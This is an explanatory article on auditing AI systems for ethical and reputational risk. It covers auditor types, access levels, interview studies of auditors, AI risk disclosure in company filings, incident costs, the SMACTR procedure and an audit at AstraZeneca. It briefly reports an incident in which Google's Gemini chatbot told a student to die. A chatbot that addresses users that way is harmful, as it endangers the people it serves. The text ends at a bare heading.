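# Auditing AI systems for ethical and reputational risk

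## What an AI audit is, who carries it out and who reads it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in reported findings. Employers, banks, social media platforms and AI developers run or commission such audits to address ethical and reputational risk. Ethical risk is the chance that a system wrongs or harms people, whether or not anyone finds out. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants may push women down the list, and a face recognition system may misidentify Black people more often than white people. Reputational risk is the chance that an organisation loses trust, customers, staff or money because of how people see its system. The two risks overlap but are not the same. A lender's model can overcharge one group for years without press coverage, and a chatbot that swears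 at a customer can embarrass its owner without doing anyone much harm.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveys the field using ten interviews and 152 questionnaires. It defines an audit as a process in which an auditor evaluates an automated decision system or algorithmic product "according to a specific set of criteria" and then gives findings and recommendations to the auditee (the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines), the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court. Later researchers have adopted this definition. It does not specify who hires the auditor or whether anyone publishes the result, so it can cover both a confidential consulting job and a newspaper investigation.

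The word "audit" has long had two senses. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Since the 1950s, social scientists have also used "audit study" to mean a field experiment designed to catch discrimination that is hard to detect. In one of these, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. AI auditing has inherited aims from both traditions. Financial auditors aim to "produce comfort", a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, while researchers who run audit studies often aim to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction.

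### Risk assessments, benchmarks and certificates

Practitioners often use "audit" and "risk assessment" interchangeably, as Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) found when they interviewed 34 people who audit AI for ethical problems for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. In a financial audit, however, the risk assessment is only an early step, in which the auditor works out what could go wrong and so where to look. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish the two by their output. A risk assessment has an open-ended output, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, so that its readers can act on it. Lam and colleagues work at or with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits. Their definition is stricter than the one in *Who Audits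 the Auditors?*, which asks only for findings and recommendations. Many of the reports that companies commission are full of advice and addressed to the client, and would probably not meet Lam and colleagues' definition.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Running one yields a score, such as 84% of questions right. An auditor may use that score as evidence, but still has to compare it with a criterion to judge whether it is good enough for screening tenants or reading X-rays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable systems, uses separate terms for these activities. Evaluation is any measurement or analysis of a system or its operator, verification is confirming that a specific claim is true, and assessment covers either. The proposal reserves "audit" for a systematic examination by a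 qualified party whose purpose is assurance, the confidence that a reader may place in a claim because someone competent has checked it.

A certificate is a statement by an accredited body that an organisation or product met a published standard when examined. An audit may lead to a certificate, but the certificate includes little of the evidence and few of the auditor's reservations. Its date matters more for AI than for most products because developers constantly change models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day can become misleading within days or weeks.

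### Planning, performing, reporting

The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed used terms loosely, but they worked through the same three stages as financial auditors: planning the audit, performing it and reporting on it.

When planning the audit, the auditor sets its scope: which systems and possible harms to examine, what period to cover and whom to interview. The findings apply only within that scope. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The legal actions against the company in several jurisdictions had little to do with accuracy and concerned how it had obtained its pictures of faces. Critics call this audit-washing, meaning the use of a narrow or weak audit to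 make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence allows.

Planning also sets the audit criteria. Lam and colleagues define these as conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion on whether the auditee has met each one. "The tool must be fair" is too vague to qualify, but an auditor can verify that "the company has calculated selection rates by sex and race from the past year's applicants". Criteria can come from a law, an industry standard or the auditee's own published principles. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) use the term ethics-based auditing for checks against ethical principles or norms. These checks focus on what an organisation ought to do beyond existing regulation, so a lawful system can still fail them.

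An auditor collects evidence from documents, interviews and tests. The auditor may run the tests, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment. In indirect verification, the auditee runs them and submits the records, and the auditor judges whether the work was sound. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues build their procedure on indirect verification, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because an auditor who designed and ran the tests would have difficulty judging how rigorous they were. With indirect verification, however, the auditor relies heavily on what the auditee chooses to hand over.

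The last stage produces a report. Brundage and colleagues say every report should state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the auditor's recommendations.

### Three kinds of auditor, and two meanings of "third-party"

| Kind of auditor | Tie to the auditee | Usual access | Who usually sees the findings | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Employee who did not build the system | High | Managers | First-party |
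| Commissioned | Outside person or firm that the auditee hires and pays | Whatever the contract grants | The client | Second-party or third-party |
| Uninvited | No contract | Often only the system's outputs | The public | Third-party; to some writers, not an auditor at all |

Internal auditors are well placed to get problems fixed, but outsiders seldom learn whether anyone fixed them. One exception came in 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

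Commissioned auditors have some distance from the organisation whose system they audit. But Costanza-Chock told Marketplace, in *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, that these auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, which stop them from publicising the problems they find.

Uninvited auditors are journalists, academics, campaign groups and ordinary users. They publish their findings, but have the least access to the systems they audit. The standard example is ProPublica's investigation of a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. Users can do similar work together without an expert in charge. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) treats their efforts as a new kind of third-party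 audit, far less structured than an expert's, in which the participants may not share a goal.

The label "third-party" causes trouble because writers use it in two incompatible ways. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* a third-party auditor has no contractual relationship with the auditee, so an auditor paid by the auditee is second-party at best. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues and from the same year, describes a convention under which third-party auditors are ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to do the audit. Its example is a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Under this convention, oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits, however influential, does not count as auditing. Deborah Raji is an author of both papers, which suggests how unsettled the vocabulary is. *Outsider Oversight* acknowledges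 the problem and recommends looking past the labels to the actual arrangements.

Lam and colleagues take a middle position, in which an auditor is independent if it either has no contract with the auditee or, where the auditee pays the fee, works under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. California has taken a similar approach in a law on independent verification organisations, which are auditors that a state agency designates as competent to assess AI risks. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may take payment at market rates from the party it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes these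 assessments as "independent, third-party", but an auditor paid by the auditee would not meet the stricter definition of that term.

A buyer or regulator who reads "third-party audit" may assume the auditor has no stake in the outcome. Researchers protested in an open letter when the hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a study as a third-party audit, because pymetrics had funded the work and its employees had co-written the paper. The terms "commissioned" and "uninvited" at least make the auditor's relationship to the company clear.

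### Three audiences

Mökander points out that technology providers use audits to reduce their risks, regulators use them to check a system against the law, and others use them to decide how to deal with a company. In practice, audits have three groups of readers, each wanting a different document: managers and boards, users and business customers, and regulators and the public.

Managers and boards need to know what is wrong and how to fix it, so a report for them can identify the faulty dataset and the team that skipped a test. Users and business customers are deciding whether to rely on a system or buy it. Most have neither the expertise nor the legal right to examine the evidence, so they need a short report that they can compare across suppliers. Regulators and the public read an audit to hold the auditee to account. A regulator needs a conclusion about a legal requirement, with enough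 of the evidence behind it to challenge the auditor. The public, which includes the people whom the system scores or ranks, has an interest in knowing about harm that the auditee might prefer not to disclose.

Brundage and colleagues propose issuing the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Lam and colleagues insist on at least some public disclosure, arguing that an audited organisation otherwise faces little pressure to change. But when Schiff and colleagues interviewed private-sector auditors in 2022, almost all final reports were for internal readers, and external reporting was mostly hypothetical. The interviews are weak evidence about audits required by newer laws, but they do describe the practice those laws try to change.

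### Governance audits, model audits and kinds of access

In a governance audit, the auditor examines the policies, roles and processes around AI systems, such as who may approve a release, who handles complaints and whether anyone keeps records. In a model audit, the auditor examines one system's data, outputs and performance. Of the 23 organisations in the study by Schiff and colleagues, ten worked on governance audits, five on model audits (which the study calls algorithmic audits) and four on both; the other four sold auditing software. Neither type of audit can replace the other, because a company with excellent oversight committees may still release a biased model, and even if a model tests well today, the company may not notice when it no longer does. Mökander draws on safety engineering, where most accidents come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than a failed component.

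Model audits of hiring tools often turn on one simple number:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 for a group is a warning sign of adverse impact on that group. Suppose a tool advances 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, so the tool gets a closer look. US federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test of discrimination. A ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance in a small pool of applicants, or because of a genuine job requirement. An employer whose ratios are all 0.8 or higher may still have discriminated unlawfully.

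How much weight any such figure can bear depends on what the auditor could see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
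- White-box access opens the whole system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further to see what changes.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material: source code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results.

An auditor with black-box access cannot tell, for example, whether a harmless answer came from the model itself or from a filter that blocked a harmful answer. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than black-box access. They also ask auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results properly. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as still typical of outside evaluations in 2026.

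### Six questions

Even a well-run audit may change nothing. Raji and colleagues note that audited companies can simply ignore the results, and they count the duties that follow an audit among the five design features they use to compare auditing systems in fields from finance to food. Their other four are scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, and professional standards. Put as questions that a newcomer can ask of any AI audit, these concerns come to six:

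1. Who audits?
2. Who pays?
3. Against which criteria does the auditor judge?
4. With what access?
5. Who sees the result?
6. What follows from a bad finding?

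## Why companies commission ethics audits, and what auditors say they do

Companies seldom explain in public why they pay someone to audit their AI. The fullest account comes from auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues. The researchers contacted 100 auditors, and 34 agreed to talk. They worked at 23 organisations in seven countries, with the most from the United States and Spain. Eighteen of the organisations, including consultancies, law firms and software start-ups, audited other companies' systems. The other five, in finance, insurance, telecommunications and retail, employed auditors to check their own. The interviews took about 45 minutes each and ran from April to August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

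### Regulation first, reputation second

The interviewees made 324 remarks about why companies seek ethics audits. Regulation came up in 104 of them (32%) and reputation in 69 (21%). The auditors agreed less on whether investors, boards or public concern were major motives. The counts measure how often a subject came up, and most interviewees were describing their clients' motives rather than their own, so the order of the two motives is more trustworthy than the percentages.

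Much of the regulation that worried clients did not yet apply to them. The auditors mentioned the EU's AI Act more than any other law, and in 2022 it was still a proposal. One auditor in the United States predicted that companies "will not feel the heat for several years", because many had made little effort to comply with the EU's data protection law even years after its adoption.

Companies worried about their reputation usually looked for an auditor after a scare, typically when a system had caused public outrage. But the motives were often mixed. An auditor in Spain said that all his clients combined a real conviction that AI should be ethical with concern for their brand. Another, in Singapore, had seen clients start out afraid of the press or the regulator and then realise that they did not want to use a bad model anyway. Several auditors said that an audit depended on one or two senior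 people who believed in it, which suggests that a company's interest may not outlast a change of leadership.

### What the auditors examined, and whom they asked

Auditors and clients negotiated the scope of each audit, often while it was already under way. An audit could take a few weeks or more than a year. Auditors focused mainly on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a given output). Schiff and colleagues attribute this to regulation, which treats AI ethics largely as a matter of managing technical risk. Clients asked for the tests they expected a law to require. Auditors paid much less attention to harms from how people use a system or from its wider effects on society.

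Most of the work consisted of identifying risks and validating models. Auditors identified risks with scorecards and questionnaires. One company in Spain assessed each product before launch using 14 questions tied to its five ethical principles. Auditors put less effort into measuring the size of these risks, and still less into reducing them. To validate models, they mostly ran statistical tests of fairness, if the client could find the data and was willing to share it. Many clients met neither condition. They had no inventory of their models and no record of why the developers had chosen one design over another. One auditor in the United Kingdom said, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits".

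Some auditors also rebuilt the models they had examined. One was pleased to have removed 20 input variables from a client's model, which left far less disparity between groups. The change may well have helped the people the model scored, but an auditor who has redesigned a model can hardly give an independent opinion of it. External auditors also hoped that an audit would lead to more consulting work, and many interviewees doubted that their work was "true" auditing. When a fairer model was less accurate, the client decided which model to use.

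Auditors spent most of their time with data scientists, engineers and technology managers, and with risk, compliance and legal staff in sectors such as finance. They seldom spoke to the public or to vulnerable groups. Someone who has lost a loan or a job because of an automated decision can describe the consequences better than the team that built the system, so rarely consulting such people probably affects which harms auditors notice and how severe they judge them to be.

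### No agreed measure of success

Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they knew that an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. Some counted an audit as successful once they had delivered the report. Others looked for lower measured bias, a more accurate model or, in some cases, higher revenue. An auditor in Spain wanted to see the client carry out the recommendations, because a report that changed nothing was of no use. Following up with clients was difficult. One auditor found that clients had stopped using several of the systems she had audited, and that her methods from the year before were already out of date.

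The final reports rarely left the client's company, but one auditor suggested editing an internal report for the company's website, partly as a "sweetener for regulators". A company that commissions an audit to protect its reputation has a reason to leave the worst findings out of the public version.

Schiff and colleagues accept that most external auditors fell short of the usual standards of independence, access and open reporting, but they consider it too early to call the field a failure. They think the auditors were doing necessary early work, such as turning vague rules into tests and persuading clients to keep records.

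All the study's interviewees worked in the private sector and almost all their clients were companies, so the findings offer little evidence about audits of government systems or investigations by journalists. The researchers found people through LinkedIn, company websites and their own contacts, and two thirds of those they approached did not take part. The interviews took place before most AI laws applied.

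### How ethical and reputational risk come apart

Auditors have to rank the risks they list, because no company can examine everything at once. A common method is to rate each failure's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. The score depends on whose loss the auditor is rating.

A hypothetical company has two AI systems. One is a public chatbot that sometimes insults celebrities. The other decides benefit claims for a government and contains an error that wrongly cuts some claimants' payments. Nobody has noticed the error, and claimants assume the decisions are correct.

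| Failure | Risk to the firm (likelihood × severity) | Risk to people (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot insults a celebrity | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Hidden error in benefit decisions | 1 × 4 = 4 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

An auditor who ranks systems by risk to the firm examines the chatbot first, while one who ranks them by risk to people starts with the benefits system. Either scandal would hurt the firm equally, with a severity of 4, so the firm's two risk scores differ only because the chatbot's insult is almost certain to become news and the benefits system's error is unlikely to. The claimants go without the money whether or not a newspaper finds out.

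The scores are crude, and the gap between a 4 and a 5 may be much larger than the gap between a 1 and a 2. They are useful for sorting risks but not for measuring them. Adding the two columns together would hide the problem, because the totals of 25 and 24 would make the systems look about equally urgent.

A firm that cares only about its reputation may even have a reason not to audit the benefits system. Once an auditor has written the error down, an employee can leak the report or a court can demand it. Jones Walker, a US law firm, instead advises companies to keep "defensible documentation", including records of tests carried out before release, because such records can reduce the harm from lawsuits and bad publicity when something goes wrong. The records are less helpful if they show that the company found a fault and didn't fix it.

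### What companies tell their investors

Stock market filings offer some evidence of which AI risks companies see as dangerous to themselves. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form 10-K. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Mentions of AI risk in these reports have risen quickly. Among the large US companies in the S&P 500, the share naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (The Conference Board, 2025), which covers filings available by mid-August 2025. The Conference Board, a business research group, later put the 2025 figure at 83% in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026). Its *AI and the New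 Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a similar rise among large European companies. Smaller companies are also disclosing AI risk more often. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share mentioning AI risk grew from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, often in generic terms.

S&P 500 companies named reputation more often than any other AI risk in 2025. The Conference Board found that 38% cited it, compared with 20% for cybersecurity. Their reasons were only partly about ethics. Forty-five companies feared embarrassment if an AI project failed to deliver promised results, 42 worried about mistakes by AI that deals directly with consumers, and 24 mentioned privacy. Companies also raised bias and fairness, according to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025), published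 in *Fortune*. A project may disappoint investors without wronging anyone, so an audit designed around these worries could leave out most of what an ethics audit should cover.

The filings are a poor guide to how much a company could lose. The Pomerantz Monitor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that a specific enough warning can help protect a company from investors who later sue over its forecasts. Companies therefore have a legal reason to list AI risks whether or not they expect them to materialise. Even so, 11 S&P 500 companies cited reputational risk from AI without giving a cause.

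Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested the warnings more directly by comparing them with 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm. They sorted the incidents by type of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and checked whether any company that had supplied or used the system named that type in its filings before or after the event. For half of the incidents, no company involved had done so.

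Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, makes errors or comes under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that kind of failure in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk Alphabet did not disclose before or afterwards.

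Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described only their own losses. Of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or unreliable systems, 245 matched passages in which the company named only itself as the victim.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies that list many risks would produce this pattern by chance. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents and counted how many incidents the company would have disclosed in advance. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society, but they actually disclosed 1%. The researchers used language models to classify the incidents and filings, and the results closely matched human checks on samples.

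A company may know about a risk but not disclose it because, in a very large business, it is too small to matter to investors. This could explain why Amazon and Apple disclosed so little. The databases used in the comparison were compiled largely from news reports, so they would not include a hidden error like the one in the benefits example. The gap between what harms people and what companies disclose is therefore probably wider than the comparison suggests.

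The gap has narrowed for some harms. Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped a social group, compared with 3% since then. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of new laws in the same period. For harms to society, the undisclosed share has fallen only from 99% to 96%.

### What an incident costs

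Economists often estimate the cost of bad news with an event study, which compares a company's share price with the price that the rest of the market would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share falls by 4% on a day when researchers would have expected a fall of 1% based on market movements, the abnormal return is −3%. Researchers add up the daily figures over a short period to get the cumulative abnormal return, which they treat as investors' estimate of the damage.

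In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. If that order holds generally, share prices give companies little reason to put bias first. Yet the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time on bias, which fits their account that regulation influenced what they tested more than reputation did.

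*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a far larger estimate, an average cumulative loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covers only five US firms. In a sample that small, the collapse of a single firm could account for nearly the whole average, so the figure is not a sensible basis for an audit budget.

Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes a further weakness in event studies of AI news, which is that news about one company can move the shares of its rivals. If bad news about the chipmaker Intel lifts its competitor AMD, an industry index that includes AMD also rises, and Intel's fall looks larger against that index than it would against an unaffected benchmark. Companies can also influence the market's reaction in advance. In research that Allmendinger and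 colleagues cite, share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

Share prices capture only part of the cost, and some losses never make the news. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses confidential reports that large US banking groups make to their supervisors. Groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. An audit that prevented such losses would pay for itself even if there were no risk of bad publicity.

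Very few incidents appear to cost enough for a company to report them individually. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies through the next 12 months of filings. The companies specifically disclosed four of them and reported a legal consequence for three more. These seven cases tended to involve large losses or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise. The researchers found no sign that companies were more likely to report the most harmful incidents, though seven cases are too few to rule it out.

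### Whether reputation is a good reason to audit

Fear of embarrassment can protect people even if the company cares only about itself. It also works where no law requires an audit, and Mökander counts it among the pressures that led companies to adopt auditing voluntarily while governments were still drafting rules. There is a precedent in US mining, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that companies report material AI incidents to investors promptly, as they already do for cyberattacks. They expect this to discipline how companies deploy AI.

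The objection is that a company protecting its reputation will direct its auditors to whatever the public is likely to see. Deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook show the limits of that approach. The victims lose their money, but the platform bears little of the cost, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. It is even harder to hold a company responsible for harms to society, because they seldom give any one person a claim against it. Even the proposal by Strauss and colleagues would cover only incidents that matter to investors.

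What companies have fixed gives some support to both sides. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition feature eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Outside pressure can change a system, but in both cases the harm was already known and someone was able to act on it.

Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to create that pressure through fines. Under the AI Act, a company that uses AI in a prohibited way can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such fines would give companies a financial reason to care about harms that cost them nothing today, but would have less effect on harms that nobody has found. In the benefits example, the prospect of a heavy fine might raise the severity for the firm from 4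 to 5. With the likelihood of discovery still at 1, the firm's score would rise only from 4 to 5, against 20 for the claimants, and the chatbot would still come first in the audit plan.

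## Audits written for a company's own managers

Outsiders seldom see the reports that auditors write for a company's managers, but two publications describe in detail how such audits work. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose a procedure for internal auditors to use while a product is in development. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. In both cases, the criteria are ethical principles the company has adopted for itself, and the main readers are its managers.

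### SMACTR, a procedure for internal auditors

Eight of the nine researchers behind the proposal worked at Google. The ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. They called the procedure SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is a document that the auditors or the product team produce during the process.

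Ordinary quality checks establish whether a system works, but a working system can still do harm, as when a power plant supplies electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted a separate ethical check, and took much of their method from industries where failures can kill people. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. US makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, which documents how they developed a device and dealt with its risks. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

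The audit produces a set of documents at each stage:

| Stage | Product and engineering teams supply | Auditors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; a statement of the principles that apply | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing records of how they built the system | Maps of the people and systems involved; interview findings; a first FMEA |
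| Artifact collection | Model card; datasheet | Checklist of the documents required |
| Testing | No new documents | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Remediation plan, written with the auditors | Final risk analysis; summary report |

Raji and colleagues invented a consulting firm, Company X, to show how the stages fit together. Its five principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

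During scoping, the auditors focus on the product's intended use and hardly examine the system itself. They ask who could be affected and how similar products have fared. The intended use matters because the same image classifier carries far more risk when it identifies tumours than when it identifies cats. For the photo booth, the stakes look low, since the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer. Developers may not notice their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review.

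During mapping, the auditors find out who made which decisions and interview them. They listen for anything the team's performance figures leave out. For example, a developer who accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real cases has made a value judgment, even if it appears in the records as a technical setting.

At this stage the auditors also begin the FMEA. The camera might not work for autistic customers, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, or anyone who wants a serious portrait. More accurate smile detection would not help someone who does not smile for photographs, because the problem is the decision to use a smile as the trigger.

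**Artifact collection.** The auditors check that the necessary documents exist. A model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet describes a dataset's contents and how it was collected. The smile detector's model card notes that people might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, the celebrity photographs used to build the detector. Women make up 58% of the dataset, which is fairly balanced, but 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger, so the auditors have a reason to test the detector on older faces. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to do so.

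**Testing.** The auditors use the FMEA to decide what to test first, then try inputs designed to make the model fail. In the example, they find that the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. The booth also puts privacy at risk because it handles images of faces, a form of biometric data.

The auditors then rank each failure as high, mid or low priority in the ethical risk analysis chart. They estimate its likelihood from how often it occurred in the tests, and its severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. If the camera ignored most autistic testers, the failure would be very likely, but a missed photograph is a modest harm, so the auditors might rate it "mid". Three grades are cruder than a score out of 25, but likelihood here means the chance that the failure happens, whether or not anyone notices. An error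 like the one in the hypothetical benefits system would therefore rank near the top.

**Reflection.** The auditors compare the test results with the company's principles and work out a remediation plan with the engineers. For the smile detector, they might agree to:

- retrain the model with more faces from underrepresented groups;
- treat a smile as a flattering pose and not as a sign of what the customer feels;
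- leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on;
- tell customers how the company stores images of their faces.

Company X could then approve the product. Only the first of these changes involves the model. An auditor who saw only the detector's outputs might never have considered the others, which concern how the booth uses the model.

After the audit, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. The leaders can review the remediation plan before deciding whether to launch. The documents go into an algorithmic design history file, which a later reader can use to reconstruct the main decisions. Auditors can also keep testing the product after release and update the FMEA with what they find.

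### When an audit stops a project

Company X's other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could overwhelm staff or separate a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors test the model on varied profiles to see whether it has learned biased associations with race or social class. At the reflection stage, the company may pause or cancel the project because the use itself looks wrong or because the team seems unable to make the necessary changes. Managers make that decision, and they can ignore the documented reason to stop that the SMACTR auditors give them.

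Managers also have to decide how much risk to accept. If a model makes more errors for one group than another, the engineers will want to know how small the gap must be before they can release it. Safety engineers usually set a threshold below which they tolerate a risk. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies could develop similar thresholds for ethical risks, but do not propose any. Lam and colleagues use a stricter definition of an audit, which requires a determination such as pass or fail. A company would have to set those thresholds before SMACTR could meet that definition.

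The procedure also begins after someone has decided that a system needs an audit. Raji and colleagues leave that decision to each organisation, so a company can follow every stage and still choose which systems to audit based on reputational risk alone.

SMACTR is a proposal, and both of its cases are hypothetical. The auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed in 2022 worked roughly as it describes, which suggests its stages are practical. Neither publication measured whether an audit of this kind makes products less harmful.

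### AstraZeneca's audit against its own principles

AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge in the UK, employed more than 76,000 people at the time of its audit. It used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects. In November 2020 the company published five principles, under which its use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial".

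The company then tried to make the principles usable. A compliance document broke each one into more concrete commitments, such as trying to use "robust, inclusive datasets". An online playbook gave developers detailed guidance, a new board reviewed high-risk uses, and an internal consultancy advised staff. Each business area could design its own rules as long as they matched the principles.

In the last quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca commissioned an outside professional services firm to audit how far its staff had adopted the principles. The company's internal audit department coordinated the work, and the firm wrote for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers. A non-disclosure agreement prevents Mökander and Floridi from naming the firm.

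The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed staff and read documents, but did not test any AI system or examine source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. This surprised some of the staff the researchers interviewed. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for the audit, went through it and evaluated the results. They joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, taking notes instead of recording so that participants would feel comfortable. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship administered by the University of Oxford. The researchers disclose this and acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report what the company wants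 to hear. They report many difficulties, but all their access depended on the company's cooperation.

### Deciding what counts as AI

Before the audit could cover AstraZeneca's AI, people had to agree on what counted as AI. The company's internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques.

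AstraZeneca's playbook listed the kinds of system that its rules covered and gave examples of systems that were and weren't included. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial, because it affected people, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. AstraZeneca then classified the covered systems as low, medium or high risk, depending on the danger they posed to people and the company and on how much they decided without human judgement.

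Managers can use a list of examples more easily than an abstract definition, but the list did not give AstraZeneca a full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify and select projects for closer review, and could not check the selection against a complete list. This is a serious weakness in an audit meant to be independent, although Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone hid a troublesome project.

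### Different standards within one company

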